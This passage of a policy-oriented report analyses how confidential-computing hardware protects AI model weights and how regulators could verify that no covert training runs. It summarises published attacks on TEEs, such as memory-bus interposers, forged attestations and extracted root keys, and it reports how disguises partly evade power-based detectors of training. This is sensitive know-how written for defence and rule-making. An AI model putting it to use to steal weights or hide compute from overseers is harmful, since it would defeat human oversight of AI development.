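At that speed, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 4,800 years. But copying the 256-bit key that decrypts them would take about five seconds once the attacker knew where to look, and the encrypted weights may be in ordinary cloud storage. Developers should erase this key from the CPU's memory as soon as the model has loaded. That gives the attacker less time but doesn't remove the risk, because the key has to be in memory at some point.

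A model that runs on the CPU is more exposed. SEV-SNP always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so a host that watches the encrypted memory can tell when a value repeats. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, that used this to recover neural-network weights and users' inputs. According to Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), AMD's recent designs can hide both the encrypted memory and the counters from the host. A rule that names only SEV-SNP would not require an operator to use these features.

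AMD said in 2024 that SEV-SNP does not protect performance counters. It advised programmers to avoid memory accesses and decisions that depend on secret data, SecurityWeek reported. This advice is sound for a short encryption routine but hard to follow throughout a large AI program. If the rule is meant to protect privacy, it should at least require the developer to test the tokenizer and any other code that handles users' text before the text reaches the GPU.

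### What outsiders know about NVIDIA's GPU mode

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few detailed outside studies of the GPU's secure mode. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, tested a single H100 with an AMD CPU. They intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU and checked what the host could see.

The CPU sends the GPU management commands through memory that the host can read. The secure mode encrypts the contents of these commands but leaves much of the surrounding information unencrypted, including sequence numbers and markers that show which command comes next. The host can therefore track the GPU's activity. It may also be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which the researchers consider a partial loss of integrity.

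The researchers also recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor. Transfers of up to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so the host could learn something about a transfer's size from timing alone. The host could also see the commands the driver used to erase memory after use, and the signal that reported their completion was unprotected.

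These findings justify improvements more than alarm, because the team did not report recovering any weights or prompts. Earlier researchers reconstructed models by watching unencrypted traffic between a CPU and a GPU, and encryption makes that much harder. The tests covered only one GPU, so they don't show how well Blackwell protects a system of eight GPUs.

The larger concern is how much the team could not examine. Model weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. The team had to mark that route's security as unknown and reason about how NVIDIA must be protecting it. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel drivers and attestation tools, but not of the firmware inside the GPU that sets up the secure mode and signs the attestation reports. The team relied partly on patents to work out what that firmware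 does.

They also scanned about 4.2 million locations through which the host can normally read the GPU's control settings. The secure mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of these settings do. These settings may be harmless, but an outside auditor currently has no way to confirm that without relying on NVIDIA.

### Minimum versions and revoked keys

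Vendors fix most of these flaws with new firmware, but the fix protects a developer only if the developer's key service refuses servers still running the old version. Otherwise, a vulnerable server would keep passing attestation.

AMD's chips get the separate signing key for each firmware version, described earlier, by repeatedly hashing a root secret. In simplified form, for version *v* on a scale from 0 to 255:

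secret for version *v* = the root secret hashed 255 − *v* times

Version 25 gets the root secret after 230 rounds of hashing, and version 24 gets it after 231. Version 25 can calculate version 24's secret by hashing once more, but version 24 can't calculate version 25's because nobody can reverse the hash. So when a verifier raises its minimum version from 24 to 25, it revokes any key stolen from version 24, even if nobody noticed the theft.

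Minimum versions do work against Fabricked, because the attack changes the virtual machine's measurement but does not give the attacker the newer firmware's signing key. AMD gives a minimum version of 5 for its Zen 5 servers, 28 for Zen 4, and 29 plus an extra flag for Zen 3. The acceptance policy needs a separate entry for each generation, since a single minimum of 5 would admit vulnerable older machines.

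NVIDIA also runs an online service that verifiers can use to check whether NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate. If the key service can't get an answer, it should refuse the server, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by blocking the connection. The key service could accept a saved answer for about a day so that servers can still restart when NVIDIA's service is down.

The acceptance policy can also deal with some of the other attacks, though not equally well:

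| Attack | What the key service can require | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD's corrected firmware | Servers that received the key before the update |
| TDX migration flaw | A corrected TDX module; no migratable machines | Flaws in other TDX features |
| StackWarp | Corrected firmware; SMT off | Other ways of disturbing a running program |
| TDXRay | The measurement of a program with the safer tokenizer | Other code whose memory accesses depend on users' text |
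| Theft of the root secret from a Zen 3 chip | A newer generation of chip | Anything already released to the old one |

Requiring a minimum firmware version cannot fix the case in the last row. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) server chips. Their attack combines a flaw in start-up code built permanently into the chip with missing write protection on the fuses that store the secret. An operator who extracts a chip's secret once can calculate its key for every firmware version, including future ones, and forge any report so that it appears to come from that chip.

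AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This answer is not convincing, because AMD's remedy was for SEV-SNP users to check the firmware version in the attestation report, and an attacker with the root secret can forge that version. The result comes from a preprint and the team tested one processor model, but the team has published its code, so others can check the claim.

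A rule should not accept EPYC 7003 chips for covered weights until AMD shows that the attack fails. Revoking individual chips would not be enough, because nobody knows which operators have extracted a secret. The regulator's own register of chip keys would not help either, because the forged report would carry a registered key.

### The time between discovery and patch

AMD released its first fix for Fabricked 115 days after the researchers reported the flaw, and told the public 139 days after that. AMD normally gives new firmware to equipment makers, which prepare updates for their own machines. Cloud providers then have to test and install those updates. A release date in AMD's May 2026 bulletin therefore marks the start of this process and does not show when any cloud became safe.

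Keeping a flaw secret gives operators time to patch it before attackers learn about it. But this practice works poorly for confidential computing, because cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, and the providers may be the attackers. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They told only AMD and left the company to coordinate with everyone else. Throughout those 254 days, customers had no public bulletin listing the right minimum version.

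Vendors could reduce the problem by giving verifiers the new minimum version number when they release the firmware. They would not have to describe the flaw, because a key service needs only the number. This would not give attackers a new way to find the flaw, since anyone who receives the update can already compare the old and new firmware to see what changed.

### What a rule should demand

Patch deadlines should depend on what a flaw lets the host do. Companies often base them on the standard severity score, which runs from 0 to 10. AMD rates Fabricked at 5.9, and its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp at 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scoring system. Both flaws score fairly low partly because the attacker needs administrator rights. In confidential computing the host has those rights from the start, so a policy that set short deadlines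 only for "critical" flaws would delay the patches for these two.

For any flaw that lets the host read or change protected memory or forge an attestation report, a reasonable starting deadline for installing a fix would be 30 days after the equipment maker supplies it. The deadline could fall to seven days once someone publishes working attack code. After the deadline, the key service should refuse the old version automatically, and servers that already hold the weights should restart and pass attestation again. If no fix exists, the regulator could require the developer to move the weights to unaffected hardware or to show how it will limit the host's access in the meantime.

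Deadlines would interrupt long training runs. AMD's fix for Fabricked is part of the server's start-up firmware, so an operator has to restart each machine to install it. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, stopping the 10,000-GPU example cluster for six hours costs $120,000. Nine such stops during the 289-day run would cost about $1.1 million, or less than 1% of the run's total cost. An update that breaks the run is a more serious risk, so operators need the 30 days for testing.

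The rule should also require outside security review of the hardware and firmware. With Intel's cooperation, Google Project Zero (2023) confirmed 10 vulnerabilities in TDX before Intel shipped it, and later reviewers found more as Intel added features. A regulator should ask for a new review after each major change and for a public summary of the results. The reviewers so far have included Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services and have their own reasons to approve the technology. At least one reviewer should therefore have no stake in the outcome.

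This requirement would matter most for NVIDIA. The company could let an independent laboratory inspect the GPU firmware and the closed parts of CUDA under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator would have little leverage if most covered workloads already depended on NVIDIA's chips, so it should agree on the terms of access with NVIDIA before the rule takes effect. If the regulator refused every unreviewed GPU from the first day, the weights would stay on ordinary servers.

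Regular re-attestation, perhaps daily, would show whether each server still runs acceptable firmware and settings. It is good at catching missed updates but much less reliable against a host that has already broken the TEE. For example, a host that used Fabricked to turn on debug mode could probably restore the original setting before the next report. Re-attestation should therefore accompany the forced restarts, and auditors should compare the firmware versions in the reports with the operator's maintenance records.

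## Testing against attacks with physical access

In 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open a server can defeat the memory encryption of current server CPUs by attaching equipment that costs less than $1,000. Vendors cannot patch this flaw in chips they have already sold, unlike most of the flaws that a hostile host exploits through software.

Physical attacks are a fairly small risk for an ordinary cloud customer. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine worries about a dishonest technician or a burglar, and the provider employs guards to stop both. A rule for large AI workloads can't always rely on those guards, because the attacker may be the building's owner or the local government. Gloria Z calls stealing keys by tapping a server's memory "relatively low-hanging fruit" under an international treaty.

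Using more sites makes the problem worse. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, explains that one honest operator can expose a false result when several run the same calculation, but any dishonest operator can leak a secret they all hold. A developer that copies its weights to data centres in five countries therefore depends on the least trustworthy of the five to keep them secret.

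### Why repeated ciphertexts are a weakness

The memory bus is the set of connections between the CPU and its memory modules. A confidential virtual machine's data crosses it in encrypted form, known as ciphertext. On current servers, the ciphertext depends on only three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

E is the encryption function. The key doesn't change while the virtual machine runs, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose one address holds either "approved" or "refused". Someone watching the bus can't read the first ciphertext, but once they learn the result of one decision, they can recognise that result whenever its ciphertext appears again.

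This works only for data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of model weights could have far too many possible values to list. Secret keys are more exposed, because some programs use a few bits of the key at a time to choose from a short table of stored values. An observer who recognises each choice can reconstruct the key.

The CPU also can't check whether a ciphertext is current. The controls that stop a hypervisor from restoring an old page don't stop a device on the bus from doing so, because the device's changes bypass the CPU.

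Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, resisted this class of attack because its encryption also varied with every write. In simplified form:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up this protection for servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. As a rough illustration of the overhead, an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up 125 gigabytes of that terabyte. The chip would also have to fetch the counters and protect them from tampering.

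### Four attacks with cheap equipment

BadRAM exploits a small chip on each memory module that records the module's size. Changing the record makes the CPU treat the module as larger than it is, so two addresses lead to the same physical location. The attacker can then reach protected data through the second address. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw's severity at 5.3 out of 10.

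BadRAM doesn't always need physical access. Some manufacturers leave the memory module's configuration chip unlocked, and Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that an administrator could then carry out the attack entirely through software. A rule should require modules that lock this chip, which costs little and prevents the software-only attack.

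Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped discover it. The same group then built Battering RAM, which bypasses those fixes. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The interposer passes the start-up checks because it starts redirecting addresses only when the attacker flips a switch (The Hacker News, 2025).

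WireTap's interposer records ciphertexts without changing them. The researchers matched these ciphertexts with known values to recover an SGX attestation key. The Ritual engineer's post says this took less than 45 minutes. The team used the key to forge an attestation and join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private. The network then sent them a secret shared among its trusted machines. An AI developer's key service could likewise accept a forged attestation and release the key to the developer's weights.

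DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Modules with a size record that the attacker can change | AMD SEV-SNP | $10, according to SecurityWeek | Access to encrypted memory and the ability to overwrite it |
| Battering RAM | By October 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Less than €50, according to KU Leuven | Read and write access to SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
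| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Less than $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Less than $1,000, according to Chuang and colleagues | Intel attestation key; signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD |

In an earlier attack on the memory bus, Lee, Jung and colleagues worked out what a protected program was doing from the memory addresses it used (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). But Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the price of the equipment at around $170,000, which allowed companies to dismiss the threat as a laboratory exercise. TEE.fail is the most important of the four for AI because it works on DDR5 memory, which most servers with recent GPUs use.

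### TEE.fail and NVIDIA's attestation

The TEE.fail team built its interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, and used it to test Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. The attack also needs administrator control of the server, so the server's owner could carry it out but an intruder with only physical access could not.

On Intel's chips, one protected program certifies the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. Chuang and colleagues recovered this program's secret key by observing it sign a single message. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's checks gave it the highest status, "UpToDate". Raising the minimum firmware version, which works against many software attacks, therefore does not stop this attack.

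Anyone with the stolen key can sign a report about any program, on any computer. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the attack took about 15 minutes, and the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at the highest level.

The team then used a forged CPU report to defeat NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. The CPU and the GPUs produce separate evidence, according to Intel's documentation for its verification service. In the design described earlier, the verifier relies on a measured program in the confidential virtual machine to confirm that both come from the same server.

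With a stolen CPU key, an attacker can put the right measurement in the report without running the program. Because the program never runs, it doesn't perform the check, and the attacker can attach a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications that use dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. One hosts notebooks in which programmers write and run code, and the other is an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection.

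A rule can't treat the GPU's attestation as a second, independent guarantee. If the CPU's report is false, the GPU's report shows only that a protected GPU exists somewhere. NVIDIA can fairly say that its GPU worked correctly, since the GPU's report was accurate about the machine it came from. But a developer's key service would still send the weights key to an unprotected computer, and a regulator would record that computer as secure.

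The sample policy's list of approved machines prevents some of these attacks, because a forged report still identifies the CPU that the key came from. The list fails if the attacker took the key from an approved server, as a dishonest owner would.

AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a virtual machine's ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but not from someone with access to the memory bus. The team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though its developers had written that part of the code to avoid leaks through timing. The team did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. An AMD server under attack could therefore produce an authentic attestation while leaking secrets from its memory.

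The researchers also took a private key from a single Secret Network machine and used it to obtain the network's master key, which all validating machines share. AI developers face a similar problem because every server that runs a model needs the same weights. Giving each server a separate decryption key makes it easier to cut off one machine, but doesn't recover the weights it has already received. Developers can reduce the risk more directly by keeping the weights at fewer sites.

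### The vendors' reply

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 paper, which says that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. Intel declined to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5 and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

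AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a report from researchers at KU Leuven and other universities. Intel also indicated to the TEE.fail team that it could not change the memory encryption through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a CPU after sale.

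The vendors' answer is partly fair, because they designed these products for guarded data centres and published the limits years ago. But companies have been selling TEEs as a way to avoid trusting the operator, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition covers attacks by people with physical access and excludes only long, invasive attacks on the chip. An attack that takes 15 minutes and leaves the chip intact hardly fits that exclusion. A rule that copied the consortium's definition and then listed current Intel and AMD chips as compliant would contradict itself.

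RAND's conditions for SL4 are stricter because they require the TEE itself to include protection against physical attack. Intel and AMD say their current server CPUs don't provide this, so a server built around them fails the condition no matter which GPU it contains. A drafter can either wait for better chips or accept the building's physical security as a substitute. Only the second option is practical for now, but the rule should describe it as a departure from RAND's wording, because the protection then depends on the people who run the site.

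The Ritual engineer's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as calling it a bad idea to try to remove the host from the trusted parties altogether. Glaze thinks the technology is meant to make it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to disclose customers' data. That is a reasonable aim for a rule against theft, but it is not enough for a regulator that suspects the provider itself.

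### Later attacks and hardware announced in 2026

DisARMed (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, August 2026) uses memory aliasing to attack Arm processors. It compromises the Linux kernel and TrustZone, Arm's older TEE, from a program without administrator rights. TrustZone is a different technology from the confidential virtual machines in this rule, so the result doesn't show that NVIDIA's Arm-based server CPUs have the same flaw. But it weakens the argument that an attacker who tampers with memory also needs control of the operating system.

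The main hardware change is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which encrypts every bus, according to VentureBeat. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* adds that each Vera CPU has its own confidential computing feature.

However, the DDR5 servers in the TEE.fail tests had encrypted memory buses too. A buyer should ask NVIDIA to state in writing whether the ciphertext changes with every write and whether the chip detects old data. A regulator should not assume that the rack resists an interposer until an outside team has tested it with one.

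NVIDIA is also working on attestation for the rack as a whole. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 described how hard it is to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. If the hardware ties these parts together, an attacker will find it harder to combine a report from one machine with a GPU from another. An attacker with a stolen CPU key could still defeat the scheme if the verifier relies on the CPU to confirm which parts are present.

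### Safeguards that a rule could add

The simplest safeguard is to keep covered workloads in well-guarded buildings. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An attacker would need several people's help to bring in an interposer, fit it and retrieve the data, and any of them might report the attack. The largest providers already pay for this security, so requiring it would cost them little. A small provider might have to rent space in a larger company's building.

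Guards are much less useful if their employer is the suspected attacker. The rule would then need guards or cameras controlled by someone independent of that employer. Guards also can't refuse a lawful order. The same post warns about national security letters, which are secret US demands for records. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. It's doubtful that a demand for records could force a company to tap its own servers, but some governments have broader powers.

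Tamper-evident racks have numbered seals and sensors that log each opening. They are cheap compared with the GPUs inside and, unlike cameras at the front door, can show that someone opened a rack. An attacker can remove the interposer after extracting a key, and the key keeps working, so evidence that someone opened the server last month is more valuable than a search for equipment today. Fitting an interposer also normally requires switching the server off, so a key service could refuse any server that shuts down unexpectedly until someone has examined it.

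Repairs are the main weakness of relying on seals. If 1% of the 1,250 servers in the example cluster needed opening each month, the owner would have a legitimate reason to break a seal 12 or 13 times a month. Having an outside witness at every repair, or recording it, would help but would slow maintenance during a long run.

Inspections have a similar limit. If a dishonest owner fits interposers to five of the 1,250 servers, an inspector who opens 50 at random has about an 18% chance of finding at least one. Raising this to 95% would mean opening about 560 servers. If the owner tampers with only one server, which is enough to steal a key, the chance of finding it among 50 is 4%. Random inspections may deter a company that fears the penalty, but inspectors would do better to check seals and identities on every rack than to search a few servers thoroughly.

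### Lists of which chips stand where

All these precautions protect a particular building, so a remote verifier needs to know that the attested machine is inside it. Chuang and colleagues report that, since TEE.fail, operators of TEE services have been moving towards checking this.

The large clouds offer different kinds of attestation. According to the Ritual engineer's post, a TDX report from Google's cloud had no Google signature tying the CPU to a Google building, although Google was working on it. Someone could therefore run the same published firmware in a basement and get an identical-looking report. Microsoft adds its own certificate, but its report measures a layer of Microsoft software that customers can't match to published source code. Amazon signs the whole attestation for its Nitro system, so the customer relies on Amazon for everything.

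*TEE Anchor* proposes endorsing each CPU with a signed certificate for its permanent identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation, which takes about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the vendor.

Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. It now ships with Intel's attestation software but supports only SGX and TDX. AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud providers. Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a separate security chip and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. That delay matters little for a server that rarely restarts. A stronger objection is that attackers can target the extra chip.

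*TEE Anchor* assumes that the organisation signing the list guards its machines honestly. If that organisation is under suspicion, the regulator should sign the list instead, after an inspector has seen each CPU in place. Because a CPU's identifier stays the same after firmware updates, this list needs less maintenance than the register of public keys suggested earlier. But the regulator still needs that register if it also distrusts the vendor, who could certify a false key for a listed CPU.

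A factory reset replaces the identifier that Intel's scheme uses. If a server has been opened under suspicious circumstances, the operator can reset the CPU and an inspector can register it again. Forged reports under the old identifier then no longer match the list of registered CPUs.

### Changes to the chips

GPUs already have on-package memory, which leaves no slot for an interposer. This is one reason none of the four attacks reads GPU memory. CPUs need much more memory than fits easily in a package, and an owner can't replace faulty on-package memory or add more. As long as the CPU uses separate memory modules, the keys that pass through it remain exposed even if the GPU is secure.

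Better encryption would remove the cause, but it needs new chips, uses memory and reduces speed. Chuang and colleagues expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which it says provides extra protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. A rule should require operators to turn it on. The mode does not stop an attacker who only reads traffic on the memory bus, because reading changes nothing in memory for the chip to detect.

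### What an attestation proves

If the verifier has good reason to trust the site, an attestation is strong evidence that a genuine chip with acceptable firmware started the expected program. The chip's entry on a signed list shows who is guarding it. The verifier can conclude that remote intruders and ordinary administrators probably can't read the weights unless they exploit an unpatched flaw. This is enough to justify releasing the key for a developer that wants to prevent theft from a large cloud provider.

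If the verifier doesn't trust the site, a valid Intel report proves only that whoever signed it had a key from a genuine chip. It doesn't prove that the program ran, that the machine was in the expected building or that any memory encryption was on. A valid AMD report is somewhat better evidence of what software started, since TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key, but it still doesn't show that the machine's secrets are safe. Developers should keep frontier weights away from a site whose government they regard as the main threat, regardless of the attestation.

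A domestic regulator can still use attestations from a company it doubts. To forge one with TEE.fail, the company would have to open a server and extract a key from it, which it could hardly claim was an accident. That, together with sealed racks, protection for whistleblowers and heavy penalties, may be enough to deter most companies. Parties to a treaty can't rely on the same deterrent, because a government that orders the tampering is unlikely to punish anyone for it. Treaty inspectors would need to control access to the machines continuously, from delivery onwards.

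## Checking that no large workload runs outside the secure mode

An attestation covers only one protected environment, so an operator could pass every check on its protected servers while training a covered model on ordinary servers in the same building. It could even use the same chips. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine without any of the approved monitoring, and that neither virtual machine can detect the other.

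On the NVIDIA servers described earlier, one virtual machine takes every GPU, so a second one would have to wait until the first shut down. That makes cheating harder, but an operator could still run the approved program when it expects an audit and a different one at other times.

### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Suppose a company declares that its 10,000 GPUs only run inference for two approved models, and gives an auditor a log of the work with hashes in place of users' data. Gloria Z distinguishes between whether each entry is accurate, meaning that the server ran the model and used the amount of compute it lists, whether the work complies with the rule, and whether the log is complete.

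A TEE running reviewed code can provide good evidence of accuracy and compliance. Completeness is harder to establish because a missing entry leaves the auditor nothing to examine.

If the rule is meant to prevent theft, the likely failure is a forgotten copy of the weights on an unprotected server. An auditor has to look for anything the developer deliberately left out, which can be quite small, if the rule is meant to prove what the developer ran.

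### How much compute a small gap allows

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that leaves 1% of its compute, equivalent to 100 GPUs, undeclared. If each GPU performs 10^15 FLOP per second, 100 GPUs at full utilisation would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they would take 289 days.

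The same percentage allows far more at a larger site:

| Size of site | GPUs in a 1% gap | Days to 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Days to 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs | 100 | 116 | 289 | 79 years |
| 100,000 GPUs | 1,000 | 12 | 29 | 8 years |
| 1 million GPUs | 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 289 days |

A domestic rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore work with rough records at a medium-sized site. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 GPUs perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year, so an auditor who can account for a quarter of them can rule out a hidden run of 10^26 there that year. To rule out a run of 10^24, the auditor would have to account for more than 99%.

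These calculations apply only to training. A single eight-GPU server, which is enough to run a covered model, makes up 0.08% of a 10,000-GPU site, so no method of adding up compute will reliably find it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this kind of checking compute accounting. The auditor estimates how much AI compute a company used in total, then checks that declared work explains a high enough share of it. In simplified form:

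unexplained compute = total capacity − verified work − verified idle capacity

The total depends on the number of chips and how hard they worked. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Suppose the 10,000-GPU cluster trains a model with 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation, but the developer declares 40%. The run takes 231 days, not the declared 289, and in the remaining 58 days the cluster could perform another 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Understating utilisation by ten percentage points therefore hides much more computation than omitting 1% of the chips from the list.

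Even an honest declaration can differ from the total the hardware performed, because developers may leave out repeated calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The auditor should ask for both figures.

### Billing records and customer identity

Cloud providers' billing records are a good starting point because a provider that falsified them would also have to falsify its accounts. But each provider's records cover only its own business, and a company that trains models in its own data centre may have no billing records for that work. The auditor should therefore ask for the scheduling records of every chip, including chips the provider uses itself.

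Billing records are also of little use if the auditor doesn't know who the customer is. Banks have to check their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and cloud providers could do the same for anyone renting a large amount of compute. They would record who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it says the compute is for. An executive order by President Biden, since revoked, included identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers. Identity checks make it harder for one developer to pose as five unrelated companies, though a customer could still lie about what the compute is for without being caught.

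Identity checks suit training better than inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, notes that training customers are usually large, identifiable companies that commit to long jobs. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many generated by other programs. For a covered model, checking the company that hosts the weights is more practical than checking everyone who sends the model a request.

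### An inventory in which every chip must answer

The most useful record for checking that no large workload has been left out is a full list of the chips in the building. If the auditor knows the identity of every GPU and can challenge each one, the operator has to explain any that does not return a valid attestation.

These challenges are powerful because their timing is random. Suppose an operator takes each of its 1,250 servers out of the secure mode for 1% of the day, about 14 minutes, to do hidden work. An auditor who challenges every server once a day at a random moment should catch about a dozen of them on the first day. Attestation takes about a second, so the auditor can set a deadline too short for the operator to restart a server in the secure mode before answering.

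Between challenges, the approved program could also check every minute that its GPUs still respond, then sign a short message with a key that exists only in its protected memory. Since a shutdown or reset destroys the keys, an unbroken series of messages would suggest that nobody had given the GPUs to another job. This design would need testing, and it would fail against an operator who had already broken into the TEE.

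A server may also fail to respond because it is broken or switched off. An operator could falsely claim that a server is under repair, so an inspector should check a sample of the unresponsive servers. A power meter can show whether a server reported as off is drawing electricity.

The inventory can be incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

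Satellites can usually detect an undeclared data centre above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. This estimate comes from a single analysis of public images, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined operator might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

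For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the limits of detection are tolerable if the operator isn't hiding the building, because a site too small to detect would need more than 289 days at 40% utilisation to reach the threshold. These limits are a much bigger problem for a treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, because 1,000 H100s could finish one in a month.

### Counters on the chip

An H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers. An auditor could in principle compare these totals with the declared work. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to change their readings. NVIDIA's secure mode also turns off performance counters to prevent leaks. The auditor would therefore need a separate meter that released only a signed total, perhaps once a day.

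*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several designs for such a meter, including a guard processor that sits in a tamper-resistant case and monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip. None has a working prototype. The survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. A project started now would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034, and a rule that takes effect before then cannot depend on it.

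### Power and network readings

Meters outside the servers don't depend on the operator's chips or software. An auditor can attach one to a power cable and protect it with seals. But electricity use is a poor measure of how many operations ran, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found with NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. A 16-bit operation on an A100 took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. The auditor has to allow for the whole range, which leaves room for hidden work:

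hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in declared work's energy + uncertainty in background energy) ÷ energy of the cheapest hidden operation

The time left free on the machine sets a second limit on hidden work. Combining the two limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. This worst case may not be achievable, but in a real test they hid work equal to 0.41 times capacity.

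The study's worst case falls to 0.059 if the auditor re-runs the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and can rule out the least demanding kinds of hidden operation. Nobody can yet deploy a reliable check of the clock speed, and the study gives no figure for a whole data centre. If 5.9% did hold across 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, hidden work could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

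Power readings are more promising for identifying the type of work. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication, often about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute.

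All the power data in that study was simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. The detector is also less helpful at a site with many legitimate training runs, where the auditor needs to know whether another is hidden among them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests another way to detect hidden training, using the electric current supplied to a real H200 GPU. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and reached 97% to 98% accuracy, but one fell to 43% when training was disguised in a way its examples did not include. Kimpson instead recorded the current during the operator's declared work, then flagged anything different. This method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods that contained hidden training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds,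 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

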